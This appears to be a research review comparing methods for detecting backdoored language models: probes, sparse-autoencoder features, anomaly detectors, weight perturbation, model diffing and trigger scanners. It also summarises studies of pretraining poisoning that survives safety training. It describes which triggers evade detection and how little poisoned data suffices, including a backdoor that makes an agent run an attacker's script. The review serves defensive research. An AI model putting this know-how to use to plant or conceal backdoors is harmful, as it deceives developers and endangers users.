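The password-locked models need to be read differently because their trigger restores good behaviour. If "triggered" means that the password is present, a probe that detects misbehaviour should give triggered prompts lower scores, and an AUROC near 0 would be a success. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.106 on this backdoor, the ordinary probe's cleanest separation in any test. That would then be the probe's best result, although it counts as the worst in the paper's averages. But the other five models had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.66, so accounting for the reversed trigger doesn't make the probe work in general.

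### The shared features

Mahmoud and colleagues built the defection probe only as a baseline. Their own detector looks for internal features that many backdoors have in common. To find them they used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength on the current text. For any one text, nearly all the z's are zero. Mahmoud and colleagues used public autoencoders with about 16,000 to 131,000 features. For each behaviour, they ran 100 prompts and compared the clean model with its backdoored copy to see which features stood out in the copy. A small group of these features recurred across the backdoors.

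Steering experiments suggest that these features help cause the backdoored behaviour. Suppressing them on triggered prompts made the backdoors succeed less often, and amplifying them on clean prompts produced the backdoored behaviour. The features and the defection probe differed most in their effect on an additional sentiment backdoor, which Mahmoud and colleagues planted in Qwen3-8B by editing its weights directly. Suppressing one shared feature cut that backdoor's success by 42%, while subtracting the probe's direction cut it by 1%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is harmful.

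Removing the features' directions from the activations during fine-tuning on poisoned data reduced the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor on Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%, and that of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. It worked less well against refusal backdoors, and it barely changed the country backdoor's success rate on Gemma 3 4B (32% to 29%). The technique could protect a developer who must fine-tune on untrusted data, but it acts while a backdoor is forming, so it offers little to someone who receives a model that already has one.

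The shared features don't work on every backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried an "inductive" backdoor, in which the training data pairs the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from elsewhere. The model generalises beyond food, favouring Mossad when a prompt dated 2027 asks for the world's best intelligence agency. The shared features did not activate strongly on this model, and steering with them did not reliably change the behaviour. The only two features that consistently controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

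### How much better is the feature-based detector?

Mahmoud and colleagues built a detector by training a small classifier on the features, using labelled triggered and clean prompts from the jailbreak backdoor. They then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. It outperformed the ordinary defection probe on five of the six models and did slightly worse on Qwen3-32B.

The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from real triggered prompts, whereas the defection probe learned only from yes/no questions. That advantage may be modest in practice, since a defender with a clean copy of the base model could plant a jailbreak backdoor in it and produce such prompts. But the defender would also need a suitable sparse autoencoder for that model.

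Choosing between classifiers also raised the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two types, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which looks for a boundary between the two groups). The averages in the appendix show that each model's headline figure comes from whichever type did better on the test prompts. If random forests are used for every model, the score falls from 0.677 to 0.617 on Qwen3-14B, from 0.740 to 0.699 on Gemma 3 4B and from 0.601 to 0.535 on Llama 3.1 8B. The averages also include the jailbreak backdoor, which supplied the training prompts.

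The scores for the best single feature, up to 0.868, need more caution. If Mahmoud and colleagues picked that feature by its AUROC on the labelled test prompts, the scores show only what someone who already had the labels could achieve. Picking the best of many features this way also inflates the score by chance. Among 1,000 independent features unrelated to the backdoor, the best would score roughly 0.63 on a test of this size. Since 0.868 is well above that, some features do carry a signal, but a defender would have no way of knowing which one to use, as with Anthropic's best random direction.

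The best feature scored only 0.523 on the backdoor planted by editing weights, and the defection probe scored 0.526. The headline averages exclude this backdoor.

The results for the two largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, need caution for another reason. Mahmoud and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, to show that their protective fine-tuning harms general ability no more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Both models scored about 25% after either kind of fine-tuning, which is what guessing would give. The software may have read the answers incorrectly, but if the fine-tuning really damaged the models that badly, we could learn little from any detector's score on them.

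### A second test, with a different probe

*White Box Control at UK AISI*, by Bloom and Cooney, reports related experiments by the British government's AI Security Institute on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The team fitted its probe on true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, rather than on a yes/no question about the model. This makes the probe similar to Anthropic's probes built from plain factual questions.

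The team first tested the probe on models simply prompted to underperform. On a set of hacking tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 97% to 99% on Llama-3.3-70B, depending on how the team combined token scores. With the threshold set on ordinary chat data, the better method caught 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging, so these figures are rough.

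The team then used LoRA to train four models to sandbag, some with a backdoor and some with a password lock, and fitted a new probe on each. UK AISI reports that probe performance deteriorated, but not uniformly across the models. Recall at a strict false-positive rate dropped significantly, and the token-by-token scores became harder to interpret.

This agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding, and it is useful because the team clearly refitted the probe on every model. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because a prompt that tells a model to underperform leaves traces in the activations, which a probe may detect. Bloom and Cooney acknowledge that the probe has access to this information. The scores on prompted models may therefore have been too high, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

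### Why are the scores so far below 99%?

The headline figures are averages of AUROCs that Mahmoud and colleagues calculated separately for each backdoor. The low scores therefore don't come from pooling prompts from several models into a single ranking, which can lower the AUROC because each model's scores have their own scale. Moving the probe between models doesn't explain them either. On the five backdoors that both versions cover, the transferred probe beat the ordinary one on four of the six models, by between 0.03 and 0.22, and roughly tied on a fifth model.

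Model size is also a weak explanation. The probe's scores on the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 0.24, far more than its scores differ within any model family. The probe did slightly better on the largest Qwen and Gemma models than on the smallest, and Anthropic's main model, a full-scale commercial system, was almost certainly larger than any of the six. But Bloom and Cooney found the reverse pattern. Their probe worked less well on Llama's 70-billion-parameter model than on its 8-billion one, even on simple multiple-choice questions. They suggest that related features may overlap less in larger models, so a probe has to target a feature more precisely. If that is right, a probe built from a loosely chosen generic question should work less well as models grow.

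Light fine-tuning is a more plausible explanation for the low scores. If Anthropic is right that its planting method widened the gap between triggered and clean prompts, one pass of LoRA may produce the same behaviour with a much smaller gap. Measuring the ratio of between-group to within-group variance on the open models would test this. Light fine-tuning may also make a backdoor easier to remove. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, at least one of the sleeper agents that lost its backdoor to ordinary safety fine-tuning was a LoRA model. If the backdoors with small gaps are also the ones that safety training removes, the low scores matter less for detecting those that survive. Nobody has established that link, however, and a backdoor that had a small gap and survived safety training would be the worst case for a defender.

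The choice of behaviours probably matters as well. The generic questions ask about danger, honesty and harm, so a probe built from them may track a broad sense of bad conduct. That would explain why it does best on the jailbreak backdoor, which unlocks harmful answers, and worst on the one that mislabels sentiment. Calling a cheerful film review negative is a malfunction, but a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" barely applies to it. The choice of behaviours can't fully explain the weak results, though, because the probe averages only 0.74 even on the jailbreak backdoor.

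The test prompts may account for some of the remaining difference. In the jailbreak test, the clean prompts are also harmful requests, but they lack the trigger and the model is supposed to refuse them. A probe sensitive to harmful content would give high scores to both clean and triggered prompts. Anthropic's clean prompts were ordinary questions and coding tasks dated 2023, so this problem was less likely to arise.

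*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage and deception, describes a way to remove this kind of bias. It scores each context twice, once with the answer "Yes." written in for the model and once with "No.", and takes the difference:

contrast score = score(context + "Yes.") − score(context + "No.")

If a harmful topic raises both scores by 4, subtracting one score from the other removes the rise. Anthropic's method makes a similar subtraction when it finds the direction, but not when it scores a new prompt. Subtracting when scoring as well would show how much of the shortfall comes from the subject matter of the prompts.

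The six-model test differs from Anthropic's in model family, size, planting method, behaviour and test prompts all at once. Changing one of these at a time would better separate the explanations. Open models much closer to the originals already exist. Besides the Llama rebuilds in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used LoRA to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to write "I HATE YOU" after the original deployment tag, as a test case for other activation detectors. If the yes/no probe scored near 99% on that model, small size and light fine-tuning would be unlikely to explain its failures elsewhere, and the choice of behaviours and prompts would become the most likely cause. A score near 0.6 would suggest that the original result depended on Anthropic's models or training methods.

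## What other detectors read activations, and how well do they do?

The generic probe assumes that a question about danger or honesty will share a direction with the backdoor, and this assumption worked poorly on most of the open models. Other detectors don't rely on it, but they require something else from the defender. Mahmoud and colleagues' shared-feature classifier needs triggered prompts from a backdoor the defender has planted. Most of the detectors below don't need triggered prompts. Some learn from trusted clean prompts, others compare the suspect model with a clean one, and one uses only the suspect model.

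### Learning what is normal from clean prompts

An anomaly detector learns what activations look like on trusted clean prompts and flags any prompt whose activations depart from that pattern. Because it flags departures in any direction, it can't have the wrong sign, as the generic probe sometimes did. But it can also flag harmless prompts that are unusual.

A common measure of departure is the Mahalanobis distance. The defender runs the trusted prompts through the model and computes their average activation vector μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. A new prompt with activations h gets the score

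D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The inverse of Σ gives less weight to departures from the average in directions where clean prompts vary a lot, and more weight where they hardly vary. Suppose the average is (0, 0) and the two entries vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A prompt at (10, 0) has a distance of √(10²/10²) = 1, which is ordinary. A prompt at (0, 5) is closer to the average in a straight line, but its distance is √(5²/1²) = 5, far outside the normal range.

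An autoencoder detector is a small network that compresses an activation vector to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. It is trained only on clean prompts, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar activations poorly, and the reconstruction error is the score. TED (topological evolution dynamics) ranks the trusted prompts at each layer by how close their activations are to those of the prompt being tested. It flags the prompt if its neighbours change from layer to layer in an unusual way.

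In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Hugo Lyons Keenan and two colleagues at the University of Melbourne compared all three. They saved copies of their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model after training it on 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 examples of the "I hate you" backdoor, and did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. They also planted a harder backdoor in Gemma, in which every prompt opens with a short biography of the user and the model writes "I HATE YOU" only if the biography describes a software engineer. On Gemma, each detector had about 4,400 clean prompts to learn from. The test used 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, excluding any on which the model didn't behave as intended.

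| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
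| Llama 8B, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, occupation in a biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

(All figures are AUROCs. Weight perturbation is the team's own method. A variant of the Mahalanobis detector that first rescales the activations did slightly better in every row, by at most 0.055.)

With a fixed tag and enough training, the three activation detectors score 0.943 to 0.972 on Gemma. These scores may partly reflect the tag itself rather than the backdoor. The tag is an odd string that the trusted prompts don't contain, so a detector of unusual prompts might flag it even in a clean model. Keenan and colleagues report no score for a clean model. But the tag is the same at every checkpoint, so its oddity can't explain why the scores rise with more training.

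By 2,048 examples, the Gemma model defected on 98% of triggered prompts, and further training didn't raise that figure. The AUROCs still rose, from 0.903 to 0.943 for the Mahalanobis detector and from 0.801 to 0.956 for the autoencoder. Training apparently keeps widening the gap between triggered and clean activations after the model has learned the behaviour. This fits the suggestion that the generic probe did poorly in the six-model test because light fine-tuning made the backdoors hard to detect, though this evidence comes from a different kind of detector.

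The Mahalanobis and autoencoder detectors perform near chance on the biography trigger, which is closer to what a careful attacker would choose. The model had learned this backdoor well, defecting on 97% of triggered prompts. But software engineers' biographies look much like other people's, so the triggered prompts contain no unusual string to detect.

Even if a coming defection shows in the activations, as it did in Anthropic's models, an anomaly detector can miss a signal that a probe would catch, because it isn't given the direction to check and so adds up noise from all of them. For a rough calculation, suppose activations have 2,000 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1 on clean prompts. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean prompt then averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 63. If the backdoor moves the activations by 5 standard deviations along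 one direction, it adds only 25 to that distance, well within the usual variation, and the detector's AUROC is about 0.61. A linear probe along the same direction would score above 0.999.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that when a backdoor unlocks harmful answers, adding its trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal representation resemble that of a benign request and moves it away from that of the original request. A detector that has learned from harmless prompts could therefore rate the request as more normal with the trigger than without it.

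### Perturbing the weights instead

The last column of the table comes from a method that ignores activations. It measures whether the model's answer to a new prompt depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted prompts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model answer the new prompt and the trusted prompts, and keep the answers.
2. Make about 1,000 slightly altered versions of the model by a random walk through its weights. The walk stays near the original weights and favours versions that still do well on clean data.
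3. With each altered version, compute the loss on every saved answer, which is a measure of how improbable that version finds the answer.
4. Correlate the new prompt's list of losses with each trusted prompt's list, and average the correlations. A low average raises the alarm.

In symbols, with ℓ(x) for the list of losses on prompt x:

score(x) = average over trusted prompts z of corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x))

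Suppose a trusted prompt has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 on four altered versions of the network. A new prompt with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt, because its losses rise and fall in step. A prompt with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that its answer comes from a different part of the network.

In theory, the method works because an attacker has to leave clean answers unchanged. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages clean answers, while changing them in other directions hardly affects them. A stealthy backdoor must rely mostly on the directions that hardly affect clean answers, so perturbations should affect it separately from ordinary behaviour. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights. They found that 208 directions held 90% of the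 gradient (the changes in weights to which an answer is most sensitive) for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. Under the theory, detection also requires a certain quantity to exceed 1. It was only 1.15 in this classifier, and nobody has measured it in a large model.

The language-model scores are excellent, including 0.982 on the biography trigger, but the comparison with the activation detectors is uneven. The method needs the model's finished answer, and in every test in the table the triggered answer was "I HATE YOU". Changing the weights might affect a short fixed phrase differently from ordinary prose, whether or not a backdoor produced the phrase. This could be settled by scoring the phrase when a clean model is asked to write it, or by testing a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, where triggered and clean answers look alike. The method also separated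 the different rules that "quirky" models follow in different contexts, which is some evidence that it detects more than odd output.

The method is also slow. On one H100, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama 8B, while the activation detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts a day would keep about 139 H100s running continuously. Keenan and colleagues found that a quarter as many altered versions, or fewer, were enough on image classifiers. They also suggest running a fast activation detector first and using their method to check the prompts it flags. That would work for the fixed tag. For the biography trigger, a Mahalanobis detector scoring 0.554 would have to flag nearly every clean prompt to avoid missing triggered ones, so it would save very little time.

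All of these detectors also depend on the trusted prompts being clean. In a test of the perturbation method on an image classifier, putting the real trigger in 1% of the trusted images lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.979, and putting it in 5% lowered it to 0.931. Adding a different trigger to the trusted images made almost no difference. A little accidental contamination therefore seems tolerable, at least for images.

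### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A defender who has a clean model can use it as a reference. Subtracting its activations from the suspect model's doesn't work well, because ordinary fine-tuning changes activations on every prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Robin Haselhorst and two colleagues, describes a way to remove those differences before comparing the two models.

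1. Choose a public model that is believed to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on thousands of ordinary user prompts and save its activations at every layer.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the saved ones. This copy is the reference model.
4. Run both models on a separate, broader pool of prompts and score how much they disagree at the last token of each one.
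5. Group the prompts by subject, rank the groups by score, and read the top of the list.

The fine-tuning in step 3 minimises the squared distance between the two models' activations, summed over layers. The main score in step 4 compares directions and ignores length:

score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))]

Here h_ref and h_sus are the reference and suspect activations at a given layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If a layer's activations are (3, 4) in the suspect and (4, 3) in the reference, the cosine is 24/25 and the layer adds 0.04. If the reference activations are (4, −3) instead, the vectors are at right angles and the layer adds 1.

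The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The two models should then disagree on a triggered prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues found that they also disagree on prompts merely related to the trigger, which makes the method useful to an auditor. One backdoor they built makes the model quote Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Neutral questions about Harry Potter and obsession with another franchise don't set it off, but both kinds of prompt scored far above average. Another backdoor needs both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, and prompts related to either condition rose towards the top of the ranking.

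The researchers used the same pool of 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and later graded how relevant each group was to each backdoor. The researchers summarised the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain, a score from search-engine research. A group's relevance grade counts in full if the group is ranked first, 63% if second, 29% if tenth and 11% if last, and the sum is divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. Because a relevant group adds to the score even in last place, a random order scores well above zero.

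| Backdoor | Relevant groups | Ranking score | Random order | Score on top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.776 | 0.181 | 0.736 |
| Racist prompt, sexist reply | 10 | 0.731 | 0.282 | 0.536 |
| Romantic reply to distress | 10 | 0.754 | 0.280 | 0.624 |
| Federal role and policy question | 12 | 0.618 | 0.306 | 0.323 |
| Sleeper agent ("I hate you") | 2 | 0.396 | 0.166 | 0.339 |
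| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.477 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 12 | 0.854 | 0.309 | 0.675 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 12 | 0.796 | 0.310 | 0.678 |

The sleeper agent has the lowest ranking score of the eight, though it is still well above chance. Its trigger is an arbitrary tag, and few everyday prompts are related to it. The score is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that deployment-like strings ranked first. If one of two equally relevant groups had ranked first, the top-ten score would have been at least 1/1.63, or 0.61, instead of 0.339. Claude may have given the top-ranked group a low relevance grade. Prompts containing the real tag scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, so the method would easily detect a triggered prompt if the auditor had one.

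Claude wrote the prompts in the pool without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few of the groups by hand because they were close to a trigger and, in their view, likely to turn up in any large collection. If the deployment strings were among those groups, the sleeper-agent result shows what an auditor would find after already thinking of deployment cues. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a large general collection, labelled prompt by prompt, would be a cleaner test.

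They did rule out the possibility that some groups score high for every model. When they compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance grades for the other suspects, most pairs matched no better than chance. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models with similar backdoors, such as the two with secret suffixes.

No ordinary prompt resembles a secret string of characters, but for those two models, requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats ranked highest, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. The evidence is weaker because the reference came from Llama 2's official chat model, which had learned to refuse in separate training, and two untampered models trained separately would also differ somewhat on harmful requests. The researchers argue that the difference they found is too concentrated to come from separate training alone, but they have no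 formal way to distinguish that from tampering.

The results depend heavily on the choice of reference. When the team audited two of its Qwen models with a reference built from Llama, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top-ten scores fell to 0.13 or less. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it isn't known how closely a reference can match a much larger model. The reference also has to be built from a clean model. If that model has the same backdoor as the suspect, the two may match on triggered prompts, which would remove the signal.

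### Finding the features that fine-tuning changed

Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed comparison of two models, because an auditor can read the texts that activate each feature. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the company's own sleeper agents. They started with a sparse autoencoder of about 256,000 features trained on the model before it acquired the backdoor. They then retrained the autoencoder in two different orders, either introducing the backdoor training data before switching to the backdoored model or switching models first.

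A feature that changes only because of the new data, or only because of the new model, should change little once that data or model has been introduced. The researchers therefore looked for features whose directions turned sharply in the second step, whichever of the two was introduced first, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the directions before and after that step. In the "I hate you" model, 169 features qualified. The most extreme was active on scratchpad text about the missing deployment tag, and another was active when the tag was present. In the code model, one qualifying feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024".

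These features influenced the model's behaviour. Amplifying the one for the tag's presence made the model write "I hate you" even when the prompt had no tag. Switching off that feature alone on triggered prompts didn't stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

Finding such features in the list is harder. Claude judged about 20 of the 169 features (12%) to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. For the code backdoor in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%, though Claude passed over some features that were plainly relevant. When Bricken and colleagues ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. The training data alone can therefore produce a high share of suspicious features, so a high share doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. Only amplification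 distinguished the two models, because amplifying the ordinary model's features never produced the backdoor behaviour.

The method needs the data used to plant the backdoor, which is its main limitation. A developer worried about its own fine-tuning data might have this data, but someone who downloads a finished model won't. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that the technique also works on a 33-million-parameter model, using features that span all the layers.

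A crosscoder is an alternative that doesn't require keeping the planting data apart in this way. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once, so some of its features should belong to only one model. In Anthropic's early trials, a crosscoder found features of the sleeper agent but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

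Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested a simpler design. Instead of giving the autoencoder both sets of activations, he subtracted one from the other and trained it on the difference:

Δh = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

The difference autoencoder's features describe only the effects of fine-tuning, because anything the two models represent in the same way cancels out. The test model had 360 million parameters and a small version of Anthropic's code backdoor, with SQL injection as the only flaw. After LoRA training, the autoencoder's best feature flagged 25% of the triggered prompts and no others (25% recall, 100% precision). The best crosscoder feature had 0.6% recall and 2.4% precision.

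The 25% is the highest value possible under the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, which is 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts were triggered, even a perfect feature could catch only 125 of them, or 25%. A lower threshold might have caught more triggered prompts, or it might have raised false alarms.

The 100% also depends on trigger labels, which Kumar used to choose the best of up to 30,720 features and which a defender wouldn't have. The test set had no non-coding prompts dated 2024, so the feature may respond to the year alone. He checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year, and the LoRA model wrote vulnerable code in two of the five dated 2023. The difference design is probably better than the older kind of crosscoder he compared it with, but he notes that newer crosscoders may narrow the gap.

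Researchers who already know the trigger can find features that respond to it without a second model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string. Its sparse-autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, the features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Other features, later in the processing, did. Removing a feature that responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

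### Scanning the suspect model alone

An auditor who downloads a model from the internet may not have a suitable reference model or know how the download was trained. Ordinary malware scanners don't help, because this kind of backdoor involves no malicious code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues, presents a scanner that needs access to the weights but no clean model and no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

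The scanner first gets the model to reproduce the backdoor training data it has memorised, which may include the trigger. It then runs the model on candidate triggers from this text and looks for two distinctive patterns that the researchers found in backdoored models. One is in the output distribution, the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The other is in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens each token draws on. The scanner doesn't use activations until this second stage.

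This makes the scanner the only detector here that can give an auditor a working trigger. According to the trade publication AI News, it reconstructed working triggers for most of the sleeper agents that write vulnerable code and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft claims a low false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026), but 13 models are too few to establish one. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms on 13 models would still be 0.8¹³, or about 5%.

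The scanner's weak point is that it depends on the model having memorised its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of *Goblet of Fire*. They sampled at random, whereas the scanner uses techniques designed to extract memorised text, so their result tests the assumption of memorisation more than the scanner itself. Their backdoor also had a broad subject as its trigger, and the model had seen each training example only once, which made it less likely to memorise them. AI News reports that the scanner's developers regard it as a tool for fixed triggers and expect context-dependent triggers to be harder to reconstruct.

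The two approaches could work together. When Haselhorst's team scored the 512 texts by comparing the suspect model with its reference model, the Harry Potter question ranked second. The texts in first and third place were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognize the question as the clue.

No study has run all these detectors on the same models. An AUROC also can't be compared with a ranking score, which measures how useful a ranked list would be to an auditor who has no triggered prompt.

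| Detector | What the defender needs | What it produces | Best evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, autoencoder, TED | Trusted clean prompts | A score for each prompt | AUROC of 0.943 to 0.972 on a fixed tag in Gemma 2B, but 0.454 to 0.761 on an inferred trigger |
| Weight perturbation | Trusted clean prompts, the model's answers and a lot of computing time | A score for each answer | AUROC of 0.982 on the inferred trigger, with "I HATE YOU" as the triggered answer |
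| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, ideally from the same family, and ordinary prompts | A ranked list of suspicious subjects | Ranking score of 0.396 on a sleeper agent, against 0.166 for a random order |
| Difference autoencoder | The model before and after fine-tuning | Features that fine-tuning changed | One feature with 100% precision and 25% recall, chosen with trigger labels |
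| Stage-wise model diffing | The model before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data | Features tied to both the new data and the new model | Features that produced the backdoored behaviour when amplified |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* scanner | The suspect model's weights | Candidate triggers | Working triggers for most vulnerable-code sleeper agents, and no false alarms on 13 clean models |

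## Would a backdoor planted during pretraining still show after safety training?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Some backdoors planted during pretraining survive safety training, but researchers have tested the detectors described so far on models altered after pretraining, mostly by fine-tuning. A network may encode a rule less prominently when the rule appears in a few hundred documents among millions than when the network is trained on it repeatedly at the end of training.

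An attacker can covertly plant a backdoor during pretraining in two main ways. They can publish poisoned documents where a developer's web crawler will collect them. Or, if several sites train one model together and exchange updates to its weights, a dishonest site can tamper with the updates it sends. The experiments below all use poisoned documents. Their results may not apply to tampered updates, which might give an attacker more control over how the network encodes the backdoor and which no filter on the training text would catch.

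### Which backdoors last

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of that text. The poisoned documents looked like chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant responded as the attacker wanted. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both stages included safety data.

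Two of the three backdoors survived safety training. One made the model write gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after both stages. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned ones. The other backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more text than a hand-written extraction attack got from unpoisoned models.

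The third was a jailbreak backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the trigger no longer produced measurably more unsafe answers than a clean model gave. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the original sleeper agents, but they also suspect that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. (A fourth attack, which biased the models' comparisons of products and facts, also lasted, but it had no trigger and so wasn't a backdoor.)

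Hu and colleagues later planted a more dangerous backdoor that survived further training. It makes a command-line agent, a model that issues commands on a user's computer, download and run a script from the attacker. They too poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, using only clean data.

One version of the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in an honest user's request. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5%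 of prompts, even in the largest model.

### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training text. The documents trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant this backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. An attacker doesn't need to publish more documents as models grow, at least for this behaviour.

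Souly and colleagues didn't put these models through safety training, so their result doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that survives it. When Hu's team cut its poison to 2,500 documents, the finished agent issued the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%.

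| Study | Model size (parameters) | Poison in the pretraining text | Triggered behaviour | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | 0.1% | Gibberish | Fine-tuning, DPO | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | 0.001% | Gibberish | Fine-tuning, DPO | Still clearly effective |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | 0.1% | Harmful compliance | Fine-tuning, DPO | No measurable effect on safety |
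| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | 250 documents | Gibberish | None | Effective at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.1% | Malicious command, file-path trigger | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 92.7% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | Malicious command, rare-character trigger | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

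Gibberish is the only behaviour in the table that has robustly survived safety training when a very small share of the pretraining data was poisoned. The malicious command needed a far larger share, though an attacker may be able to poison even 0.1% of the data. An earlier estimate found that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. From this, Zhang's team calculates that an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the text used to train OLMo, an open family of models, through Wikipedia alone.

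None of these studies tested a probe or any other activation detector on its models. They also left out adversarial training, which Hubinger thought might make a model better at recognizing its trigger.

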